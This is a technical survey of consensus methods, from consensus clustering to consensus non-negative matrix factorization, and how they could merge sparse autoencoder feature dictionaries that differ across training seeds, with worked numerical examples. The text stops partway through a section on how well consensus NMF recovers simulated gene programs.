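# Consensus methods for merging interpretability dictionaries across training runs

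## Why repeated training runs give different feature dictionaries

Consensus methods merge the results of several training runs into one, because a result that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of a single run. Biologists use them to group genes and cells, and other researchers use them to extract topics from large collections of text. More recently, researchers have applied them in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. One of the field's main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits a network's internal state into a long list of simpler parts, and each newly trained SAE produces a partly different list.

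### From activations to features

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, then updates that vector at each layer. The numbers in the vector at a given layer are the model's activations. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 768 activations per token at each layer. Single activations are hard to interpret because the same one tends to be high in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent those features must then overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

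An SAE is an attempt to undo this. Given an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder, which is the matrix E with its offsets e, gives every feature a score. The sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the survivors are the coefficients z. The decoder multiplies each column of D by its coefficient and adds up the results, plus a constant vector d, to get the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is therefore a direction in activation space, and there are usually many more columns than dimensions. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to lower a loss, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write in a general form:

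L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α R(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty with weight α that keeps the number of active features low. In the older design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and R is the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores on each input and zeroes the rest, so it doesn't need the penalty.

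As a toy example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions with no offsets, and k = 1. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gets scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The SAE keeps only the 2.0 and reconstructs the activation exactly, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The activation (3, 0.5) gets scores of 3, 0.5 and 2.2, so the SAE keeps only the 3 and reconstructs (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. Without the sparsity rule, all three features would fire on the first activation and their sum would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct value.

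A feature is one learned unit of an SAE, consisting of its column in D and its coefficient on each input. The dictionary is the full set of features. A run is one complete training of an SAE, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, most importantly the initial values of E and D.

### How much two runs agree

If a model has a definite list of features and SAEs find it, two runs on the same activations should produce the same dictionary, whatever the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Their main experiment used Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Every run saw the same data in the same order, so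 the runs differed only in their initial weights.

They paired the features of two runs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In this comparison, 42% of features were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

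Paulo and Belrose then added seven more seeds on Pythia, for nine runs in all. About 35% of the features in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature independently had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would remain unmatched. So features must differ in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing in almost every run and others in almost none. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fit this decline better than one that falls to zero.

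Many of the unmatched features seem interpretable. An automated pipeline used a language model to describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature fires. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in a single run also scored well. One of these, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, so anyone who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed this feature.

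Features that fire more often also tend to match better across runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared TopK runs on a different layer of the same Pythia model and found that matched features had an average similarity of 0.514 in the rarest group and 0.964 in the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose saw the same broad pattern, but a fair number of their unmatched features fired more often than features present in all nine runs.

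The overlap between runs depends on several training choices. Within Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as dictionary size or k increases and rises with longer training. Dictionary size probably explains some of the higher overlap reported in earlier work. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the features in one SAE had a close match in another, but those dictionaries held just 3,072 features each. Llama's lower figure combines the effects of a bigger dictionary and a bigger model.

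The sparsity rule has a large effect on how much dictionaries differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
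| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cutoff for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At about the same number of active features, ReLU SAEs are far more repeatable than TopK SAEs but noticeably worse at reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues instead ranked TopK highest, with an average matched similarity of about 0.80. I don't think these results flatly contradict each other. Average similarity and the share of features above a cutoff are different measures, and Song's group tuned each design for agreement before comparing them, whereas the other comparisons held sparsity roughly fixed. Their ReLU SAEs also contained many features that almost never fired, which lowered the average similarity.

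In the GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. A large k can make features much less stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70m, using three seeds at each of three values of k. About 64% of features had a match in both other runs at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128, and only 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% had a match in both.

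All these figures may somewhat overstate how consistent SAEs are across runs. Lim and colleagues point out that their runs received the data in one fixed order, which probably makes them easier to match. The Pythia and GPT-2 experiments above also used a fixed order. It is unknown how much the runs would agree if each received the data in a different order.

### Harmless differences and real ones

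Some differences between dictionaries don't affect the SAE's output. Reordering an SAE's features, moving each row of E along with its column of D, changes the weight matrices but not the function they compute. Doubling a feature's direction and halving its coefficient also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Standard training fixes the scale by holding every column of D at length 1, and matching accounts for the order. The 42% and 30% figures were measured after both corrections.

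One source of real disagreement between runs is that training can get stuck. The loss is not convex. It has many separate low points, and the seed decides where the descent begins. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which an SAE with two units and k = 1 has to learn two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The right answer gives each feature its own unit and has zero loss. But suppose training reaches a state where one unit is dead and the other has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½), so that it scores both inputs equally. Both inputs then get the reconstruction (½, ½), each with a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1. The gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot leave this state.

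Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for a wide range of ways in which features can lump together, but not how often training falls into one. On their synthetic data, with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 85% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the traps didn't prevent it from recovering most of them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to local optima, and suggest that TopK increases it because its output jumps whenever a feature enters or leaves the top k. They would have expected different optima to share more features.

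A dictionary with spare capacity may also split one concept into several narrower features, and there are many ways to divide it. Song and colleagues built data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 units on it. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. When there are more units than concepts, several learned directions can approximate the same true one about equally well, and each run ends up with its own selection. They call this selection ambiguity. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the features are bad, since each of these dictionaries was close to correct.

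A related problem, absorption, arises when one concept implies another. Shi and colleagues describe a simple example from Chanin and colleagues, in which feature B ("border collie", say) occurs only when feature A ("dog") does. If each unit represents one feature, both fire on a border collie, with a total coefficient of 2. If the border-collie unit also includes the dog direction, the dog unit doesn't need to fire on border collies. The reconstruction is still perfect and the total coefficient drops to 1, so an L1 penalty favors this second arrangement, which leaves a "dog" feature that fires only on other dogs.

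If different holes give about the same loss, different seeds could end up with different ones. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, suggested this in a blog post on an early version of their experiments. Paulo and Belrose are more doubtful in the published paper. Absorption gets worse as k shrinks and as training goes on, but agreement between seeds improves in both cases, which would be surprising if absorption were the main cause. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that the standard test for it wasn't designed for feedforward layers.

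Sometimes no single set of directions is the right one. Any two directions in a plane can describe every point in it, as long as they don't lie along the same line. If a model uses a whole plane for something, one run may pick one set of directions and another run a rotated set, with nothing in the data to favor either. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in a synthetic setting with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a shared plane. Across seeds, the 80 came back almost every time. Those in the plane had a reappearance probability (the chance of a match in another run) of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs found the plane itself. It is harder to establish whether the unstable features of real language models arise this way, and Gerasimov's group says that their evidence doesn't cover every such feature.

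### What theory asks for

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely, apart from order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns this into a definition that one can test without knowing the true features. Under this definition, two independent runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same directions and coefficients once their order and signs are matched.

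A dictionary can be unique even when it has more features than dimensions. Song and colleagues draw on a classical theorem with three main requirements. Each activation must be an exact combination of at most k features. No two different combinations of that size may produce the same activation (the spark condition). The data must also include a sufficiently varied set of combinations. In the toy SAE from earlier, the spark condition holds for k = 1 because no two of the three directions are parallel, but it fails for k = 2. For example, (1.2, 1.6) is both 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), and the activation alone isn't enough to determine which description is right.

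To guarantee a unique dictionary of n features, the theorem uses k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and k = 64, the main setting in the GPT-2 experiments, it is roughly 10³⁶³, far more than the billion tokens in the training set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness at realistic sizes. Much less data may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples in the 16-feature case and still recovered the true dictionary at an average similarity of 0.97.

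Other results establish uniqueness in different ways. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features if it has enough units, the true directions have no positive overlap, and the features are so rare that almost every input contains just one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, provided that each input contains only a limited number of them and the data meet further conditions. These are strong assumptions for real text, where many things are usually true of a word at once.

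Tang and colleagues show that when an SAE has more units than there are true features, many solutions reach zero loss and some of them recover none of the true features, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. Nelson and colleagues add that coefficients in the usual SAE designs can't be negative, so dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which the classical theory rules out. They also doubt that the encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a cutoff, is powerful enough to find the best combination of features even when the dictionary is right.

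Two training runs can agree on feature directions without agreeing on coefficients. For some dictionaries, two encoders can provably reconstruct equally well while activating different features for the same input. In practice, two TopK runs on Pythia 160M had an average similarity of 0.813 between matched directions, but on a given input, only about 40% of the features active in either run were active in both.

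### Consensus as a response

One response to this disagreement between runs is to give up on the idea of a true list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing activation space, not a complete or universal one. Another response is to change the training so that runs agree more. Consensus methods leave the training unchanged and combine the results. Researchers train many SAEs with different seeds, find the features that recur, and keep or average those.

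Whether this is a good idea depends partly on whether a feature found in many runs is more likely to reflect something in the model. Song and colleagues argue that such a feature is more probably a stable abstraction from the data than an artifact of one run. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives this some support. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so SAEs don't produce recurring features from just any input. But all the runs in a comparison share a loss and a dataset, so a mistake that lowers the loss can recur as reliably as a real feature. Absorption is the obvious candidate. The Supreme Court feature also suggests that failing to recur is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

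The other claim is that a merged dictionary works better than one from a single run for a monitor, a procedure that reads a model's activations to flag behavior of concern, such as deception. This is appealing because a warning that depends on the seed is hard to trust, and a single run may lack a feature the monitor needs. However, a monitor uses coefficients, and these can differ between runs even where the directions match. Someone who merges the directions of ten SAEs still has to choose an encoder to compute the coefficients.

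## Consensus clustering: counting how often items are grouped together

Biologists ran into the problem of different runs giving different results about two decades before interpretability researchers did. In the early 2000s, they measured gene activity in tumor samples and used clustering algorithms, which group similar items, to look for unknown subtypes of cancer. With thousands of genes but only a few dozen patients, a slightly different set of patients or a different random start could produce different subtypes. In *Consensus Clustering*, Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003) proposed running the algorithm hundreds of times and recording how often each pair of items ended up in the same group.

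### The consensus matrix

The user chooses a clustering algorithm and a number of clusters, K. The procedure is then:

1. Draw a random subset of the items. Monti and colleagues drew 80% of them each time.
2. Cluster the subset into K groups.
3. For every pair of items in the subset, record whether they share a group.
4. Repeat many times. Monti and colleagues used 500 runs for hierarchical clustering, which starts from single items and keeps joining the closest groups, and 200 for a slower algorithm.
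5. For every pair, divide the number of runs in which the two items shared a group by the number of runs that included both.
6. Cluster all the items one last time, using these shares as the measure of similarity.

Step 5 produces the consensus matrix, M. Its entry for items i and j is

M(i, j) = Σₕ M⁽ʰ⁾(i, j) / Σₕ I⁽ʰ⁾(i, j)

where M⁽ʰ⁾(i, j) is 1 if run h put the two items in one group, and I⁽ʰ⁾(i, j) is 1 if run h included both. The denominator matters because a run that leaves out an item has no information about its partners. With 80% subsets, a given pair appears together in only about 64% of runs.

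As an example, take four items, A to D, with K = 2 and five runs that each use three items. Suppose the runs return these groups:

| Run | Groups | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B}, {C} | D |
| 2 | {A, B}, {D} | C |
| 3 | {A}, {C, D} | B |
| 4 | {B, C}, {D} | A |
| 5 | {B}, {C, D} | A |

The counts for the six pairs are then:

| Pair | Runs with both | Runs in one group | M |
|---|---|---|---|
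| A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B, D | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

The last step is hierarchical clustering, where the distance between two items is 1 − M and the distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one item in each group. The clustering joins A and B at distance 0, then C and D at distance 1/3. Stopping at K = 2 gives {A, B} and {C, D}, which are 11/12 apart. No single run could have returned this result, because none contained all four items.

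The matrix also measures how consistently the items in each group are put together. The average of M within a group is 1 for {A, B} but 2/3 for {C, D}. Item C's average with A and B is 1/6, so it belongs with D, though less securely than A belongs with B.

Clustering the consensus matrix didn't always beat clustering the raw data once. Monti and colleagues compared the two on six gene-expression datasets with known tissue or tumor types, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the known types and about 0 for chance. On tumors from four tissues, hierarchical clustering scored 0.83 on the raw data and 0.92 on the consensus matrix. On a small leukemia dataset, with K set to the true value of 3, the score rose from 0.46 to 1. The scores were almost the same on three datasets, and the consensus score was lower on central nervous system tumors (0.55 against 0.63). The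 tests were fairly easy, because the researchers had first narrowed the data to genes that mark the known types.

Averaging many runs of one algorithm can't remove a bias that all the runs share. Simpson, Armstrong and Jarman (2010), in *Merged consensus clustering to assess and improve class discovery with microarray data*, therefore averaged consensus matrices from different algorithms. On noisy simulated data with four true groups, the averaged matrix correctly indicated four, whereas a hierarchical algorithm alone indicated five. Swift, Tucker and colleagues (2004), in *Consensus clustering and functional interpretation of gene-expression data*, tried a stricter rule that grouped two genes only if all four of their algorithms did. This kept about 80% of the variables in a dataset of repeated control measurements, but only about 25% in a lymphoma dataset. Because one poor algorithm could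 block a grouping that the other three found, they also developed a version with an adjustable threshold.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Each K gives a different consensus matrix, and Monti and colleagues look for the one whose entries are closest to 0 or 1. They plot the cumulative distribution CDF(c), the share of pairs whose entry is c or less. If every entry is 0 or 1, the curve jumps at 0, stays flat, and jumps again at 1.

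As K rises toward the true number of clusters, more pairs are never grouped together, and the area under the curve grows. Past the true number, the algorithm has to split real clusters. Different runs split them differently, so more entries take intermediate values and the area grows little. The rule is to choose the largest K for which the relative increase in area, which Monti and colleagues write as Δ(K), is still sizeable.

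This rule requires a good deal of judgment. On a dataset of childhood leukemias with six known subtypes, Δ(K) suggested five clusters, but the matrices showed a six-cluster structure. One unusual sample had formed its own cluster. Δ(K) also can't be used to choose between one cluster and two. At K = 1 every entry of M is 1 and the area is 0, so the relative increase from K = 1 to K = 2 is undefined.

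A simpler score, the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC), is the share of pairs with middling entries. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, compute it as

PAC = CDF(0.9) − CDF(0.1)

and a lower value means a more stable clustering. In the four-item example, two of the six pairs (B with C, and C with D) fall between the limits, so PAC is 1/3.

### Stable clusters in data that have none

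The main criticism of consensus clustering is that it finds stable clusters where there are none. John and colleagues simulated a single Gaussian cloud, which has only one cluster (K = 1), and ran the method for K from 2 to 10. PAC, for which lower values indicate more stable clusters, fell steadily as K rose and was lowest at K = 10.

They found the opposite bias in a related method from Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*. The method uses nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of gene measurements by combining a few patterns without negative numbers. Because the result depends on the random start, Brunet and colleagues ran NMF repeatedly on the same samples, grouped the samples by their dominant pattern each time, and built a consensus matrix over the runs. This is closer to comparing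 SAEs across seeds, since the data stay fixed and only the start changes.

To choose K, they used the cophenetic correlation. Gaujoux and Seoighe (2010) describe it in *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* as the correlation between the distances 1 − M and the distances at which hierarchical clustering joins each pair. The correlation is 1 for a perfectly clean matrix and about 0.95 in the four-item example. On the simulated cloud, John and colleagues found that it was highest at K = 2, the smallest K available.

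Even in real data, the most stable K isn't always the most useful. On 38 leukemia samples, 50 NMF runs from random starts agreed perfectly at K = 2 and less well at K = 3. Brunet and colleagues still chose K = 3 because it matched the known disease types.

Part of PAC's upward bias follows from arithmetic. If every run assigned items to K equal groups at random, any two items would share a group in about 1/K of the runs. At K = 5, all entries of M would be near 0.2 and PAC would be near 1, as it should be for noise. At K = 20, the entries would be near 0.05, which is below PAC's lower limit, so noise would get a perfect score of 0.

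Monti and colleagues had checked for false clusters by running the method on two simulated datasets with no clusters, and they correctly concluded K = 1 for both. But they relied on the shape of the CDF curve, which climbed gradually with no flat stretch, and automatic use of PAC doesn't include inspecting the curve. The data also differed. One of their datasets was a uniform cloud in 600 dimensions, whereas the program that John and colleagues used places items in a plane before mapping them into many dimensions. A cloud that varies in only a few directions is probably easier to divide the same way every time, and real gene data are closer to that case because many genes rise and fall together.

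The biases also appeared in real data. PAC was lowest at K = 10 in three of five published cancer datasets and at K = 2 in the other two. The NMF score was highest at K = 2 in four of the five.

Researchers still use consensus clustering to discover classes. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* presents it as the most robust and objective of several approaches and divides 80 samples into two clusters, of 44 and 36. The clusters showed no significant association with subspecies, sex, age class or reported health. They may reflect unrecorded biology, but Δ(K) can't distinguish two clusters from one.

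### When stability is no evidence of clusters

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory behind these failures. It defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples of n items:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C(S), C(S′))]

Here C(S) is the clustering of sample S into K groups, and d is the share of items on which two clusterings disagree after the best possible renaming of the groups.

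Most results concern k-means, an algorithm that looks for the K centers with the smallest average squared distance from each item to its nearest center. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studied an idealized version that always finds the best centers. Its instability goes to zero as the sample grows if there is a single best solution, whether or not K is right, but stays above zero if several solutions tie. Ties usually come from symmetry, and real data are rarely symmetric, so with enough data every K should look stable.

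Points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, for instance, have no clusters, but the best two centers for a large sample will always be close to 1/4 and 3/4, and the best three will be close to 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Results can also be stable when K is too small. If data contain three clusters and two of them are closer together, idealized k-means with K = 2 will merge those two every time. Different samples will lead to different mergers only if the three clusters are equally far apart.

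Von Luxburg calls this result "distressing" but thinks it comes largely from the idealization. Actual k-means starts from random centers and often stops before reaching the best solution. Suppose the data form two well-separated bell curves on a line and K is 3. With a suitable method for choosing the starting centers, about half the runs split the first cluster and half split the second, so the results are unstable. At K = 2, nearly all runs agree. Instability can therefore be a sign that K is too large, at least in simple cases. When K is too small, stability depends on the details. In one example with three clusters and K = 2, runs nearly always merged the same two clusters when all three had equal weight, but not when one held 60% of the data.

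These examples involve two kinds of instability. A new sample shifts the cluster boundaries slightly, which von Luxburg calls jittering, and a new random start can lead the algorithm to a different solution, which she calls jumping. She expects jumping to matter more in practice. The SAE comparisons in the previous section measure only jumping, because the runs shared their data and differed in the seed. A feature that recurs in all of those runs could still depend on the particular text in the training set.

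Subsampling has a milder form of the same weakness. Two random 80% subsets share about 80% of their items, so an accidental clump in the original data will appear in most subsets. Von Luxburg warns that if the perturbation is too small, the algorithm will always return the same result and the stability will be trivial. If the perturbation is too large, it may destroy the structure the researcher is looking for.

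Jittering does give some information about where the boundaries lie. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved an upper limit on instability that depends on how much data lies close to the cluster boundaries, so a very unstable clustering must cut through a dense region. But they also constructed stable clusterings that cut through dense regions, so stability doesn't guarantee that the boundaries avoid them. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and conjectures that stable boundaries run through sparse regions in most real cases.

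### Comparing with a simulated null

The practical reply is to ask whether the clusters are more stable than those the same method finds in similar data without clusters. M3C, the method of John and colleagues, builds the comparison data from the real data in a way that keeps the correlations between genes:

1. Find the principal components of the real data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.
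2. Replace each sample's position along each component with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the same standard deviation.
3. Convert these positions back into gene measurements. The result is one Gaussian cloud with about the same correlations as the real data.
4. Run consensus clustering on the cloud and compute PAC for every K.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 100 times, then run consensus clustering once on the real data.

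For each K, this gives 100 null values of PAC to compare with the real one. If o of the B null values are less than or equal to the real value, the p-value is (o + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 100, the p-value can't go below about 0.01, so M3C also fits a beta distribution to the null values to estimate smaller p-values. A second score, the relative cluster stability index (RCSI), is the logarithm of the average null PAC minus the logarithm of the real PAC.

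On a simulated cloud without clusters, the p-values were correctly non-significant for every K, but the RCSI didn't distinguish this false structure from real structure. In simulations with two to six true clusters, the RCSI was about 10% more accurate at choosing K than the p-values, which did about as well as plain PAC. It therefore seems sensible to use the p-values to decide whether there are clusters and the RCSI to help decide how many.

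John and colleagues then reanalyzed seven published datasets. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, PAC was lowest at K = 10, but comparison with the null favored K = 4, the number in the original publication. Two other datasets, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, had seven reported subtypes each but showed no significant evidence of any clusters (lowest p-values 0.15 and 0.27), though a high p-value doesn't prove that there are none. This is a serious warning about published subtypes, but neither study had used Monti's method to find its subtypes. The lupus study had used ordinary hierarchical clustering and the breast cancer study NMF.

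A low p-value is evidence against a single Gaussian cloud, but a single skewed or curved cloud might also produce a low p-value. M3C doesn't formally test one K against another, and John and colleagues caution that significant clusters may not reappear in an independent dataset.

### When the items are features from different runs

In all these methods, the items stay the same from run to run. A patient may be missing from some subsets and change groups between runs, but can always be identified. When researchers merge SAEs, the items are features, and every run creates new ones in an arbitrary order. Two features from different runs never appear in the same run, so their entry in M has a denominator of zero and is undefined.

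Similarity between the features' directions can replace shared membership as the basis for clustering. Suppose one run has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The first directions of the two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, as do the second directions, but the other two cross-run pairs have a similarity of only 0.28. Clustering by similarity recovers two groups, each with one feature from each run. Consensus NMF clusters gene programs in the same way, then averages each group into a single program.

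An entry of M counts agreement over many runs, whereas a cosine similarity compares only two vectors. With cosine similarity, agreement is counted after clustering, as the number of runs that contribute a feature to a group. Ordinary clustering may put two features from one run in the same group, which makes that number harder to interpret. As with PAC, a similarity score needs a null baseline, because some unrelated directions will be similar by chance.

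Tokens can serve as the fixed items, since every SAE can process the same text. Cluster-of-clusters analysis, described in *Multiple kernel learning for integrative consensus clustering of omic datasets* (Cabassi and Kirk, 2020), uses patients in a similar way. It clusters the same patients separately in several datasets, lists every resulting cluster as a row of zeros and ones showing which patients belong to it, and then applies consensus clustering to the table. For SAEs, the table would have a row for each feature and a column for each token. But clustering the columns would group tokens, and a consensus dictionary needs groups of features. Cabassi and Kirk also point out that the method gives every cluster equal influence, so a poor dataset can spoil the result, as presumably could a badly trained SAE.

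Size is another obstacle. According to *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning*, ordinary consensus clustering is computationally prohibitive for datasets with tens of thousands of cells and genes. The nine Pythia runs in the previous section have 294,912 features in total, which form about 43 billion pairs. Von Luxburg also expects the theoretical conclusions about k-means to hold for around 10 clusters but not for 100, and a consensus dictionary could need tens of thousands.

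## Consensus non-negative matrix factorization

Consensus non-negative matrix factorization (cNMF) clusters the components from many runs and averages each cluster into a single component. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*. cNMF is a close precedent for merging SAE dictionaries because it merges learned directions, whereas consensus clustering groups a fixed set of items by how often different runs assign them to the same cluster.

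### Cells as mixtures of programs

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Cells tend to switch genes on in groups. A gene expression program is one of these groups, with a weight for each gene. Kotliar and colleagues distinguish identity programs, which are specific to one type of cell, from activity programs, such as cell division or the response to low oxygen, which can occur in many types. Sequencing measures only the sum of a cell's programs, so the counts from a dividing muscle cell are the muscle program and the division program added together.

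Clustering works poorly on such mixtures because it puts each cell in only one group. An earlier study of brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory) had labeled one cluster "proliferative precursors". Kotliar and colleagues found that it contained several cell types, including immature muscle cells and dopamine neurons. The cells had been clustered together because they were dividing.

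Matrix factorization lets a cell use several programs at once. If C is a table with N cells as rows and H genes as columns, the factorization is

C ≈ UG

where G has K rows, one per program, and U gives the usage of each program in each cell. In non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), neither U nor G may contain negative numbers. A cell here corresponds to a token in an SAE, a program to a feature's direction, and a usage to its coefficient.

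Like SAE training, NMF can stop at many local optima. Kotliar and colleagues ran NMF 200 times on the same simulated data and found that the components closest to each true program varied considerably between runs. The local optima often split one program into two components or merged two programs into one. Results from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic modeling method, also varied a lot, while those from independent component analysis (ICA) varied less. Principal component analysis (PCA) has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a seed, but its components were mixtures of the true programs, so even perfect agreement between runs doesn't show that the components are correct.

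### The algorithm

Before factorizing, Kotliar and colleagues select the 2,000 genes whose variation most exceeds what their average level would predict. They divide each gene by its standard deviation so that highly active genes don't dominate. The procedure, which they adapted from a method for finding patterns of mutation in cancer, is then:

1. Run NMF R times on the same table, with the same K but different seeds. Run r gives U⁽ʳ⁾G⁽ʳ⁾ ≈ C.
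2. Divide every program by its length, so that ‖g‖ = 1.
3. Stack the programs from all runs into one matrix with RK rows.
4. For each row g, compute the average distance to its L = ρR nearest neighbors among the other rows, D(g) = (1/L) Σ ‖g − g′‖. Drop the row unless D(g) < τ.
5. Group the remaining rows into K clusters with k-means.
6. In each cluster, take the median weight of every gene. This gives K consensus programs. Rescale each so that its weights sum to 1.
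7. Keep these programs fixed and fit the usages again. For each cell c, find the non-negative numbers u₁ to u_K that minimize ‖c − Σₖ uₖgₖ‖², then rescale them to sum to 1.
8. Keep the usages fixed and fit the programs again, this time to all genes and in standard units.

The default ρ of 0.3 roughly requires at least 30% of runs to find a program. With 100 runs, the filter looks at each row's 30 nearest neighbors. If 40 runs find a program, every copy has 39 others close by and passes. If only ten runs find it, every copy has nine close neighbors and 21 distant ones, which push the average distance above τ. The 30% threshold is approximate because the filter averages distances and doesn't check that the neighbors come from different runs. The filter also can't distinguish a true program from a recurring mistake, so it will keep a merge that appears in half the runs but remove a real program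 that appears in a tenth of them.

Kotliar and colleagues chose τ separately for each dataset by plotting a histogram of D and cutting off its long right tail, which gave values between 0.03 and 0.10. These limits are stricter than the cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 that researchers often use to match SAE features. For vectors of length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so a distance of 0.10 means a similarity of 0.995, and the 0.7 cutoff corresponds to a distance of about 0.77.

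### A worked example

Suppose there are two genes and two true programs. Program A consists almost entirely of gene 1, and program B almost entirely of gene 2. Three runs with K = 2 return the following components:

| Run | Component | Scaled to length 1 | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (0.995, 0.100) | 0.05 |
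| 2 | (1, 10) | (0.100, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (20, 1) | (0.999, 0.050) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.67 |

The second component of run 3 is a merge of A and B. With ρ = 1/3, L is 1, so D is the distance to the nearest neighbor. Setting τ to 0.2 removes the merged component and keeps the other five rows.

K-means then finds one cluster with three copies of A and another with two copies of B. The cluster medians are (0.999, 0.050) and (0.050, 0.998), which become (0.952, 0.048) and (0.048, 0.952) after rescaling. For a cell with expression (2, 1), the refit gives usages of 2.05 and 0.95, so about 68% of the cell's expression comes from A and 32% from B. Run 3's copy of A still contributes to the result even though that run missed B.

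The median is a second safeguard. Without the filter, the best k-means solution would put the merge in B's cluster. That cluster's mean would be (0.269, 0.901), noticeably contaminated by gene 1, but its median would be (0.100, 0.995).

### How well it recovers known programs

Kotliar and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by simulating 15,000 cells of 13 equally common types. In four of the types, 30% of the cells also expressed one activity program, which accounted for 10% to 70% of their gene expression. About 6% of the simulated cells were doublets, a common laboratory error in which two cells are recorded as one. The researchers generated 20 replicates at each of three noise levels.

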